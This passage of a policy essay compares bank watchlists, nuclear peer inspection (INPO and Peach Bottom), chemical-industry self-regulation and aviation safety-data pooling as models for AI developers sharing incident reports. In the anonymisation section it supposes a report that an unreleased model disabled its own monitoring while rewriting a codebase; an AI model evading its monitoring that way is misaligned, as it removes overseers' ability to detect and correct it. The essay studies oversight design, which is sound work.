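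A message on COSMIC can also reveal that the bank that sent it accepted a customer it should have turned away, and FATF notes that MAS uses what it learns from COSMIC in its wider surveillance of financial risk. A bank with weak controls therefore has some reason to stay quiet while sharing is voluntary. No public evidence shows that any of the six banks has done so, but the published totals don't show how much each one contributed.

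AI developers could reasonably accept a government agency as the convener for sharing reports on hostile accounts, organised copying of their models or groups that try to build weapons. They would have more to fear from sending that agency reports on how their own safeguards failed. If both kinds of report went through one channel, developers might send fewer of each.

Limiting COSMIC to six banks also means that criminals they expel can turn to the other 150 or so, which receive no warning. FATF wants MAS to admit more institutions for this sort of reason. But a watchlist could leak from more places in a larger group, and MAS would have to supervise how every member uses it.

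### Activity and prevented crime

None of the published figures directly measures how much crime these arrangements prevent. The number of firms registered under 314(b) shows only how many filled in a form. The number of reports measures activity, but banks face penalties for reporting too little, so they have reason to report doubtful cases.

The S$1.6 billion attached to COSMIC's reports is the value of transactions that looked suspicious, not money that was recovered. According to FATF, Singapore's financial intelligence office passed on 11% of the reports it received, and of those, 17% started an investigation and 14% supported an existing one. At those rates, investigators would have received about 51 of COSMIC's 461 reports, started about 9 investigations and used another 7 reports in existing ones. The COSMIC reports probably did better than that, because they combined information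 from more than one bank and involved larger sums, about S$3.5 million each.

COSMIC's volume was modest in any case. A separate MAS programme pushed Singapore's main retail banks and digital banks to improve their own data analysis, and they filed 2,694 reports under it in the second quarter of 2024, up from 270 in the same quarter two years earlier. Better use of a bank's own records can evidently produce far more reports than sharing information with competitors. The stronger case for COSMIC is that it found networks the banks might otherwise have missed, though only two in a year.

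Closing an account prevents crime only if the customer was a criminal and couldn't easily move elsewhere. While most banks are outside the platform, a criminal can often just switch to one of them.

JMLIT's arrests and frozen assets are better evidence, but an arrest isn't a conviction, and a court may later release restrained money. The agency says the taskforce "contributed" to these results. Police could have obtained some of the same bank records through court orders, though more slowly, so the taskforce's own effect is smaller than the totals by an unknown amount. The nearest equivalent for 314(b) is in FinCEN's figures. Among the cases that law enforcement agencies nominated for its 2021 awards, investigators had analysed eight reports that mentioned 314(b). In all eight, the bank's investigation had benefited from another firm's answer. These were hand-picked successes, but they connect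 sharing to cases that investigators considered important. Terrorism, the law's original concern, appeared in only 58 of the 17,384 reports that mentioned 314(b) in 2020.

As COSMIC expands, MAS could measure its effects better by admitting the new banks in stages and comparing those that join early with similar banks still waiting, on how much criminal money investigators recover and how long suspicious accounts stay open. It could also track what happens to customers after a bank closes their accounts.

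### Customers who did nothing wrong

The most serious objection to these exchanges is that one bank's mistaken suspicion of a customer can spread to other banks. Such mistakes could be common. Suppose two banks have the same one million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and each bank's software catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each bank would flag 900 launderers and 9,990 innocent customers, so only about 8% of its suspicions would be correct.

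If the second bank examined its own records separately and flagged the same customer, the suspicion would be much stronger. Both banks would flag about 810 launderers and about 100 innocent customers, so 89% of their joint suspicions would be correct. In practice their errors would overlap more, because an unusual but honest business will look odd to both banks. But if the second bank copied the first bank's opinion, the share of correct suspicions would stay at 8%, and the innocent customers would lose two accounts instead of one.

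Following this logic, MAS answers the objection by saying that a bank should not end a relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on the watchlist, The Edge Singapore reports. Banks decided to monitor 91 customers more closely, which suggests that sharing information doesn't automatically lead them to end the relationship. MAS also says it will weigh wider sharing against the danger of "undue de-risking", in which banks avoid trouble by dropping customers who pose no real threat.

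The reply would be more convincing with evidence about mistakes. Nobody outside the system can tell how many of the 1,152 closed accounts belonged to innocent people, or how often a second bank's review contradicted the first bank's suspicion. Closing the account is usually the safe commercial choice, since a small customer's fees rarely justify the risk of a penalty. A rule against relying on shared information alone is also hard to enforce if a bank can always find another reason in its own files.

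Members of Singapore's parliament raised a similar worry in September 2026 while debating a separate law that lets police order banks and telecoms companies to share information and disable accounts used in scams. They asked about innocent people who might lose access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

COSMIC's defenders can fairly answer the charge of mass surveillance by pointing out that most customers never reach the threshold and that the law restricts what banks may do with the information. TMNL's defenders could not say this. These limits give less protection to a customer who crosses the threshold by mistake. Rules against tipping off often prevent a bank from explaining its suspicion, so the customer has no chance to correct the error.

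AI developers that warn each other about suspicious accounts could adopt MAS's rule and require each recipient to check its own logs before it closes an account. Unlike the banks, they face no general law against tipping off, so they could tell most customers why they lost access, hear appeals, and pass any corrections on to the other companies.

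## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: peer inspection with and without penalties

In most of the exchanges described so far, a member learns only what the others choose to report. US nuclear operators also inspect each other. Every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends two weeks at each site, and the industry's chief executives hear how the site scored. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also aimed to repair a shared reputation, but for about fifteen years it required no outside inspection and penalised nobody.

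### Why one accident threatened every operator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter federal rules and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's account of INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews. Officials told him that each utility used to behave like an "island unto itself".

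The accident showed nuclear operators how much risk they shared. People who lost confidence in one plant could turn against all of them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could impose new rules on operators that had done nothing wrong. The Price-Anderson Act also limits an operator's liability for an accident and makes the other operators contribute if the damage exceeds its insurance. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it pushed the industry to act.

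### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO's first programmes were plant evaluations, training, assistance to operators and the exchange of operating experience (Pate 1986). INPO removes the site's name from lessons that other plants could use and posts them on a private website, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. Inspectors also look at how well a plant uses such lessons, whereas most exchanges never find out whether anyone acts on a warning. In 1986 Pate, then INPO's president, met the heads of one utility partly because it had not trained its operators on earlier control-rod mistakes at other plants.

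An inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other operators for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and take another week or two to write up and review their findings. Around 2010, INPO covered 26 utilities, which operated 104 reactors at 66 sites.

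INPO is expensive to run. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025 was $3 million. INPO matches industry salaries so that it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a private session of an annual conference, its president tells the utilities' chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose site scored 4 has to explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites that scored 1. About 40% of sites get a 1 and nearly all the rest get a 2 or 3, so a 4 or 5 stands out. A bad grade embarrasses the person who controls the budget, whereas in the cybersecurity exchanges a busy employee often decides whether to share.

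Poor grades also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) charges sites with top grades lower premiums. NEIL is a mutual company, owned by the operators, that insures their plants against on-site damage and lost power. INPO membership is voluntary only in a formal sense, because NEIL requires each operator to belong or show that it has equivalent oversight. When the Oil Spill Commission reported, no operator had ever tried the second option.

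A higher premium is a more credible threat than expulsion because it hurts only the badly run operator, which remains a member and keeps reporting. NEIL can also raise premiums in small steps, as graduated sanctions require.

INPO can turn to the NRC as a last resort. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive told the Oil Spill Commission that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed specific faults.

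### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for more than three years. Much of the evidence comes from a letter Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, including managers and supervisors who were unwilling to confront poor work, and told the chief executive, Lee Everett. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. The inspectors listed 431 shortfalls, according to TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, a record kept by a local campaign group. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". Everett's managers reacted so defensively to the results that Pate sent another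 letter.

During 1986 INPO made a follow-up visit, and Pate wrote again and met Everett privately. The NRC's assessment that June also criticised management's defensive attitude, and in November the NRC's chairman spoke to Everett in private. INPO found some improvement at its next inspection and raised the grade to 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented these outsiders. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after its investigators confirmed that operators had been sleeping on shift (Stello, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, 1988). The NRC no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the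 plant safely (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988).

The Oil Spill Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate, in his own letter, credited the engineers with the decisive role. INPO had inspected the plant three times in two years and had correctly identified bad management, but it did not know how bad things were in the control room. According to later interviews, operators there played video games, and on one occasion everyone was asleep. Because people behave better when inspectors are watching, a group that relies on occasional inspections also needs a safe way for insiders to report problems.

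Everett then asked INPO to form a panel of managers from other utilities to advise on the plant's recovery. The company did not review its plan properly with the panel before submitting it to the NRC in August 1987. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and would have required psychological assessments for operators. Pate told the board committee that operators would surely ask why their managers needed no such screening. He also warned that improvements were unlikely to last without changes at head office. In September the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's account at a public meeting, and INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO presented its latest findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why it was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised.

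INPO also had trouble getting information. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation into the sleeping, and agreed only after a long telephone call from Pate. One INPO manager then went to the company's headquarters to read the seven-inch pile of interview notes.

On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed Everett and wrote to the board committee that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He said that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but that apparently nobody at head office had been held accountable. He supplied copies of the letter for every director and asked the company to show it to the plant's co-owners, NEIL and senior NRC officials. The company's president resigned on 3 February and Everett retired in April, according to TMI-Alert.

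In August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million. NRC (1988) describes this as its largest penalty ever for a utility, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the company would not contest it. By then the shutdown had cost the company more than $90 million.

Peach Bottom is weak evidence that peer pressure alone can move a stubborn chief executive, although it became a symbol of INPO's power within the industry. Private criticism had failed for three years, and by the time Pate's letter succeeded, the plant had been idle for nine months and was losing millions of dollars a month. The case does show how a private body can use the power of others. INPO never expelled the company. It took its complaint from the chief executive to the board, then tried to inform the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator, all of whom could hurt the company in ways INPO could not.

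### How much safer the plants became

A typical US reactor in the 1980s produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, output was about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year. In a study of worker safety for a federal commission, StoneTurn found that emergency shutdowns had fallen by more than 90% since Three Mile Island.

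These improvements are large, but nobody can say how much of them INPO caused. Every US operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident. StoneTurn had six weeks for its research and could not get access to anyone at INPO. Operators also had a commercial reason to take INPO's advice. An INPO executive told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer that delays a model to fix its safeguards may just lose sales.

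### Responsible Care and the firms that joined

The chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island was the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Canadian companies had started the Responsible Care program in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

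The US programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. A code might require a company to keep reducing its waste without setting a numerical target.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a member | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | The member itself |
| What they assess | How well the plant performs | Progress in adopting the codes |
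| Who hears the result | All the chief executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator | The trade association |
| What a poor result leads to | Follow-up visits, higher premiums and possibly NRC action | Offers of help |

The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

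King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme worked without penalties. Their data covered 3,606 US chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of those firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox used plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency on their emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by how small a spill the agency required firms to report. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions, E*, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

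E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by number of employees, and the other terms are estimated coefficients. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and E*, so a plant did not look dirty merely because it was large. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved their scores more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this stricter test had little data on how a firm's performance changed with membership. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about concluding that the programme slowed members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.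 The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before.

King and Lenox partly blame adverse selection, in which weak performers join because they gain most from the group's reputation. Suppose outsiders think equally well of every member. Membership might then be worth $5 million to a firm with a bad record, but only $1 million to a clean firm that people already trust. If joining costs $2 million in paperwork, only the bad firm joins, and membership soon means little. If inspectors also make the bad firm spend $4 million on real improvements, it no longer gains by joining, and membership becomes more valuable to clean firms.

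The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence that members were dirty. The association imposed the programme on its existing members, so many of the dirty firms had presumably joined before there was a programme to hide behind. King and Lenox also found little difference between later entrants and existing members. The data fit at least as well with moral hazard, in which firms make less effort once they are members because nobody checks. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem alongside adverse selection.

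Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. The same economists also found that membership reduced accidents. Companies may have put more effort into preventing explosions than into cutting routine emissions, because an explosion damages the company that has it.

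### What outside certification changed

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify each member. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme fulfil its promise. Later studies give little support for that.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. An early draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had found that emissions fell, so the result depends somewhat on the method. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136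 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing, because the association had replaced its codes with a management system, and a company can have excellent procedures for reducing pollution without reducing it much. INPO's teams, by contrast, watch people work and grade the results. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has a published safety framework. An auditor who only confirmed that each company had one and followed its paperwork would probably repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

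The programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, and King and Lenox's results show that this comparison is needed to judge the programme's effect.

The nuclear and chemical industries differ in more than their use of penalties, so the contrast with INPO doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. INPO supervised 26 utilities in 2010, while the chemical association had about 180 members in the 1990s. Nuclear plants also had a regulator that could close them. The Oil Spill Commission cites research that credits Responsible Care's achievements mainly to executives who pressured laggards at industry meetings. The emissions data suggest that any such pressure was too weak, probably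 because nobody brought independent grades to the meetings.

### Inspectors from a rival company

Most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies. A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers if one in Georgia learned to run its reactors better, and it gained some protection from an accident that would hurt both. These operators probably lost almost nothing by helping each other and may even have benefited, so the main drawbacks of sharing were effort and embarrassment. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, but operators that sell identical electricity still have few secrets that would help a rival.

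AI developers would reveal much more to a peer inspector. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inspecting Google DeepMind would learn which unreleased models it had and how well they worked, and would remember this even if barred from using it. The Oil Spill Commission faced the same problem when it considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling. The industry's regulator warned that companies might resist inspections that revealed proprietary technology to competitors, and the head of ExxonMobil suggested that only some of INPO's principles would apply.

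The nuclear industry now has the problem as well. E&E News reports that some companies developing new reactors doubt that they need to cooperate through INPO so closely, or at least so soon. These companies are start-ups with rival designs, so in this respect they resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do.

An AI inspectorate could avoid the worst of this by using only permanent staff and barring them from joining a developer for some time after they leave. But it would lose much of what INPO gains from peer inspectors, who take good ideas back to their own plants and whose criticism is hard to dismiss. It would also have to pay salaries that AI researchers would accept. Inspectors could concentrate on security, monitoring and incident handling, which reveal less about how to build a better model.

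The insurance sanction would be harder for AI developers to copy. It works because nuclear operators need the cover and nearly all of them buy it from a company they own together. The largest AI developers could pay for most losses themselves, so a higher premium might not worry them. A mutual insurer could have more influence if a law required developers to carry cover for very large accidents.

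### Whether the grades should be secret

INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade after the December 1985 inspection, but the reactors remained licensed to run until the NRC's order fifteen months later. People who lived nearby had no way of knowing the grade. The Oil Spill Commission says that the lowest grade, a 5, triggers a shutdown, which may have been true by 2010 but wasn't in 1986. A member of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) told the NRC's chairman that this was "not a time for regulatory oversight in secret". The state later ordered the company and INPO to release their files, and the company appealed. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

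Despite INPO's secrecy, the public had some warning, because the NRC also criticised the plant. In July 1986 it told a congressional committee that Peach Bottom was among the ten most hazardous plants in the country, according to TMI-Alert. Residents still lacked INPO's detailed evidence about who was responsible. AI developers largely have no capable regulator, so keeping their grades secret would hide much more from the public.

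INPO's defenders argue that people speak more freely in private. The Peach Bottom case supports this only in part. Confidentiality seems to have made the inspectors candid, but not Philadelphia Electric, which understated the problem and resisted handing over its investigation. In January 1985 INPO gave the company a separate note that bluntly criticized timid managers and a lack of support from head office, explaining that it kept such subjective comments out of its evaluation reports. Two months earlier the company had agreed to let the insurer NEIL see those reports. INPO may have had other reasons for the separate note, but inspectors will probably write more guardedly when they know that a low opinion can raise a company's premium.

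A club can keep the inspectors' notes private and still disclose more than INPO did in the 1980s. It could send the grades to a regulator automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether a friend's plant is bad enough to report. It could also publish how many members received each grade. With only six AI developers, journalists would soon ask each one whether it had received the worst grade, and a company that scored well would have a strong reason to answer.

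## Airlines pooling safety data through a neutral body

Through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, US airlines send flight recordings and crew reports to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which removes identifying details and shows each airline how it compares with the others. NASA runs an older system that takes reports from individual pilots and air traffic controllers. Both systems can usually hide who sent a report because so many similar aircraft are flying, but it would be much harder to hide which of six AI developers had an accident.

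### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, but according to NASA (2021) there was no system for warning other airlines. In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

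Anyone who works in aviation can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes the process in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). NASA's experts first look for urgent hazards and alert the people who can deal with them. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

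Many reports describe the reporter's own mistake, and the FAA can act against a pilot's licence. FAA regulations therefore bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement. A pilot who files within 10 days of a possible violation and meets some other conditions also gets immunity from FAA penalties, according to *Flying*. The immunity covers only the person named on the form. *NASA clarifies its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) reports that some pilots had tried to file for a colleague as well, which left the colleague unprotected. Requiring separate reports also gives NASA more than one account of the event.

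This immunity is most useful to a pilot who suspects that someone else noticed the mistake. Controllers must report aircraft that come too close together, so a pilot who stays silent risks a penalty that filing a short form could have prevented.

The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, but the reports go to NASA, which can't take away anyone's licence. The FAA never sees the names in the reports, so it can't misuse them. If it received the reports directly, pilots would have to trust every inspector to ignore what they had read.

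Many airlines run a similar programme for their own staff. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials reviews each report, and nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs or deliberate falsehood. Airlines can then pass accepted reports to ASIAS.

### What airlines send to MITRE and get back

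Seven airlines signed memoranda of understanding when ASIAS began in October 2007. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. Under its published principles, participants may use the data only to find, track and reduce safety problems across the whole aviation system, never to punish anyone. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can access that data directly.

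These principles limit use of the data to system-wide safety, which rules out advertising a rival's bad landings, although they don't explicitly mention commercial comparisons. MITRE also doesn't give airlines the figures they would need for such an advertisement.

Besides crew reports, ASIAS holds data from aircraft computers on more than 32 million flights and FAA radar data on more than 120 million. The aircraft data are especially valuable because they include events that the crew didn't notice or chose not to report. Once an airline has agreed to send these data, it can't easily hold any back, as with the Dutch banks' pooled payments. Only organisations that contribute can use the confidential data.

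MITRE is a convenient intermediary because it doesn't compete with airlines and can't fine them. The FAA funds the programme, but NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, says MITRE's role reassures operators with privacy concerns.

Since 2010 airlines have been able to compare their own results with a group figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline came in too fast or too high on 120 of its 40,000 landings last quarter, or 30 per 10,000. If the group's rate was 20 per 10,000, the airline learns that its rate is 50% higher and can look for the cause in its training or at particular airports. It doesn't learn which airline did best. The comparison also arrives late. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear.

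### Nineteen years of alarms at Denver

In 2004 Denver's airport finished work on one of two parallel runways that are only 2,600 feet apart, and aircraft approaching them side by side began to set off each other's collision alarms. The alarms come from TCAS, cockpit equipment that warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if a collision seems possible, orders them to climb or descend. Most of the orders at Denver were unnecessary, because TCAS's designers had not allowed for such closely spaced approaches. The orders still forced some pilots to abandon landings and others to fly too low.

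In October 2008, the ASIAS board commissioned a study of where these orders were most common. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, adopted a measure to reduce them in December 2010. A year later, after reviewing the pooled data, the FAA identified Denver as the only airport that needed the measure.

The remedy took another twelve years. According to CAST's *TCAS Sensitivity Level Command* (2023), the group first considered using a signal from the ground to make the equipment less sensitive, but dropped the idea in 2014 for lack of resources. It had also asked the FAA to change how aircraft approached the runways. CAST estimated that this change would take one person two months and cost $50,000, but it extended the deadline seven times.

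In June 2019 controllers began keeping converging aircraft 1,000 feet apart in height. Pilots received fewer orders at that stage but more on the final approach, so the overall rate hardly changed, according to the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022). Many crews no longer wanted the orders, and in about 17% of the operations the FAA analysed, they had switched the equipment to a warnings-only mode while the aircraft were still converging. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that United, Southwest and Delta let their pilots do this. The FAA worried that pilots would start to ignore alarms at other airports too.

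ASIAS then provided the analysis for an FAA and industry panel, whose work led to a new approach path angled 3° from the runway's line. The FAA introduced it on 30 November 2023. Aireon's *Tracking Mitigation Efficacy* reports that orders fell from 466 in the 60 days before the change to 18 in the 60 days after. Aireon sells the tracking service that produced these figures, and it compared autumn with winter. Neither is likely to explain a 96% fall, though, and the count has since stayed at about 20 every 60 days.

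Denver's pilots already knew about the alarms, but the pooled data showed that the problem was specific to Denver, which helped the FAA decide where to act. The airlines could not redraw the approach paths themselves, and ASIAS could not make the FAA do it. AI developers should often be able to act faster on a shared warning, because each can change its own model.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

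Auditors had already found weaknesses in how the FAA used ASIAS. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that it captured confidential data from 95% of airline operations but was still years from predicting risks. Guzzetti (2013), in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, also criticised FAA inspectors' limited access. By 2021 the programme covered 99% of operations, but the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis, according to DOT OIG's *FAA Has Made Progress in Implementing ASIAS, but Work Remains* (2021). The airlines' trust depends partly on keeping inspectors away from confidential data, whereas poor prioritisation does nothing to maintain that trust.

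On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found evidence of the danger in several datasets.

| Data | What they showed near the airport | What limited their use |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | These were only 0.5% of reports about the airport |
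| TCAS orders to climb or descend | 13.9 per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally | TCAS gives no orders below 900 feet during descent |
| Radar positions | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet in height, October 2021 to December 2024 | ASIAS did not actively monitor them |
| FAA's automated risk flags | 874 events, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers classed none as near collisions |

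Comparing airports by TCAS orders would have made Washington look safer than average. Helicopters crossed the approach paths at low altitude, where TCAS suppresses its orders, and about half the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record its milder traffic warnings. ASIAS data had shown some risk near two bridges but could not show the same pattern closer to the runways.

Somebody monitoring the radar data could have seen where the encounters were concentrated, but the total is easy to misread with hindsight. The 15,214 encounters made up 1.6% of commercial operations, and in many of them the pilots were probably keeping the other aircraft in sight, as the rules allowed. Only 85 brought the aircraft within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA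 Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates conflicted.

PSA took part in ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but it had no access to the radar data on close encounters and found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. The Army did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it learned of this. A system that removes identities and reports only trends can therefore leave out the people who could fix the problem.

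Some people had recognised the danger without pooled data. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but FAA managers did not adopt the idea. Immunity from the regulator also does little for employees who fear their managers. A former quality specialist at the control tower told the NTSB that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad, and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

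The NTSB recommended that the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in a close encounter between aircraft, and publish a database of them. Publishing radar positions should do little harm to the airlines' trust, because the airlines did not supply that data in confidence. Outsiders have little access to the confidential data. Even the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's approval for each request and to publish anything from the answer. In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026).

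### Hiding one developer among six

AI incident reports may be harder to anonymize than airline reports. Several airlines could have sent a report about a Boeing 737 that landed too fast at Denver. But if an AI developer reports that an unreleased model disabled its own monitoring while rewriting a large codebase, competitors may need only one more detail to identify the sender, because they know roughly which companies have such a model and what they use it for.

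Suppose each detail in a report rules out half the remaining possible senders. A recipient can rule itself out, which leaves 44 possible senders among 45 airlines and five among six AI developers. About five details would then narrow the airlines to one or two, but only two details would narrow the developers that far.

Averages also reveal more about each member when the group is small. If a neutral body announces that six developers had an average of two incidents each, a developer that had one knows that the other five had eleven in total. If five developers share their numbers with each other, they can calculate the sixth's exactly. With 45 airlines, 44 would have to collude to do the same.

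ASIAS started with only seven airlines, so having few members doesn't necessarily make an arrangement fail. But even seven airlines make many similar flights, which matters because MITRE gives participants group figures rather than accounts of individual events. AI developers could share group figures on common problems, such as how often a known type of jailbreak succeeds per million attempts. They would first need to agree on what counts as an attempt and a success, or the averages would mean little.

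Serious AI incidents are too rare for pooling alone to hide which developer a report came from. A neutral body could remove more details from each report, but engineers may need those details to find the same flaw in their own models. It could also hold reports back and release several together, but a dangerous flaw might go unfixed in the meantime. Admitting smaller developers and companies that use the models would make a report's source harder to identify, but it would also increase the risk of leaks.

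For the worst incidents, members should probably assume that rivals will guess who sent the report, and rely on strict limits on how members can use it. A neutral body could still check the facts, keep the sender's name from the public and decide which details other members need. It should also keep a confidential way to contact the sender, so that it can ask questions and warn any outside company whose systems were involved.

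Immunity is harder to copy. The FAA can offer it because the agency would otherwise impose the penalty itself. An AI developer may worry more about lawsuits, lost customers and what its rivals will learn, most of which a regulator can't waive. Anyone designing a scheme, including Singapore's proposed AI incident-reporting pilot, has to decide what protection they can promise.

Protection for individual employees may be more practical. If engineers could report incidents confidentially to a neutral body, a company that withheld an incident report would have to consider that its staff might already have filed one. But if only four people knew about the incident, their employer could probably work out who had reported it, so engineers would need protection from retaliation as well as confidentiality.

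## Irrigation courts and laboratory experiments on shared resources

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have shared a river's water under their own rules since at least 1435, far longer than any information exchange among banks, airlines or nuclear operators has lasted. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied these farmers and other communities to work out why some groups look after a shared resource while others ruin it. Her conclusions need some adjustment for AI developers, because using information doesn't deplete it the way taking water depletes a river.

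### Who gets the water in Valencia

The Turia River feeds eight main canals, which irrigate about 16,000 hectares. Most farms cover less than one hectare. The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, and the boundary between irrigated and dry land is older than the Christian conquest of 1238, so everyone knows who may draw water.

The rules change with the water supply. In the rare years when water is plentiful, farmers take as much as they want whenever the canal is running. Usually water is short, and farmers take turns in a fixed order along the canal. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next rotation. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most.

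The fixed order lets farmers spot cheating without going out of their way. The next farmer in line is already standing by his gate, so he notices if his neighbour runs over time, and the neighbour notices if he starts early. Each canal community also employs guards, who answer to an elected head called the syndic. The syndic must farm land on the canal himself, and he can lose his job if he treats people unfairly.

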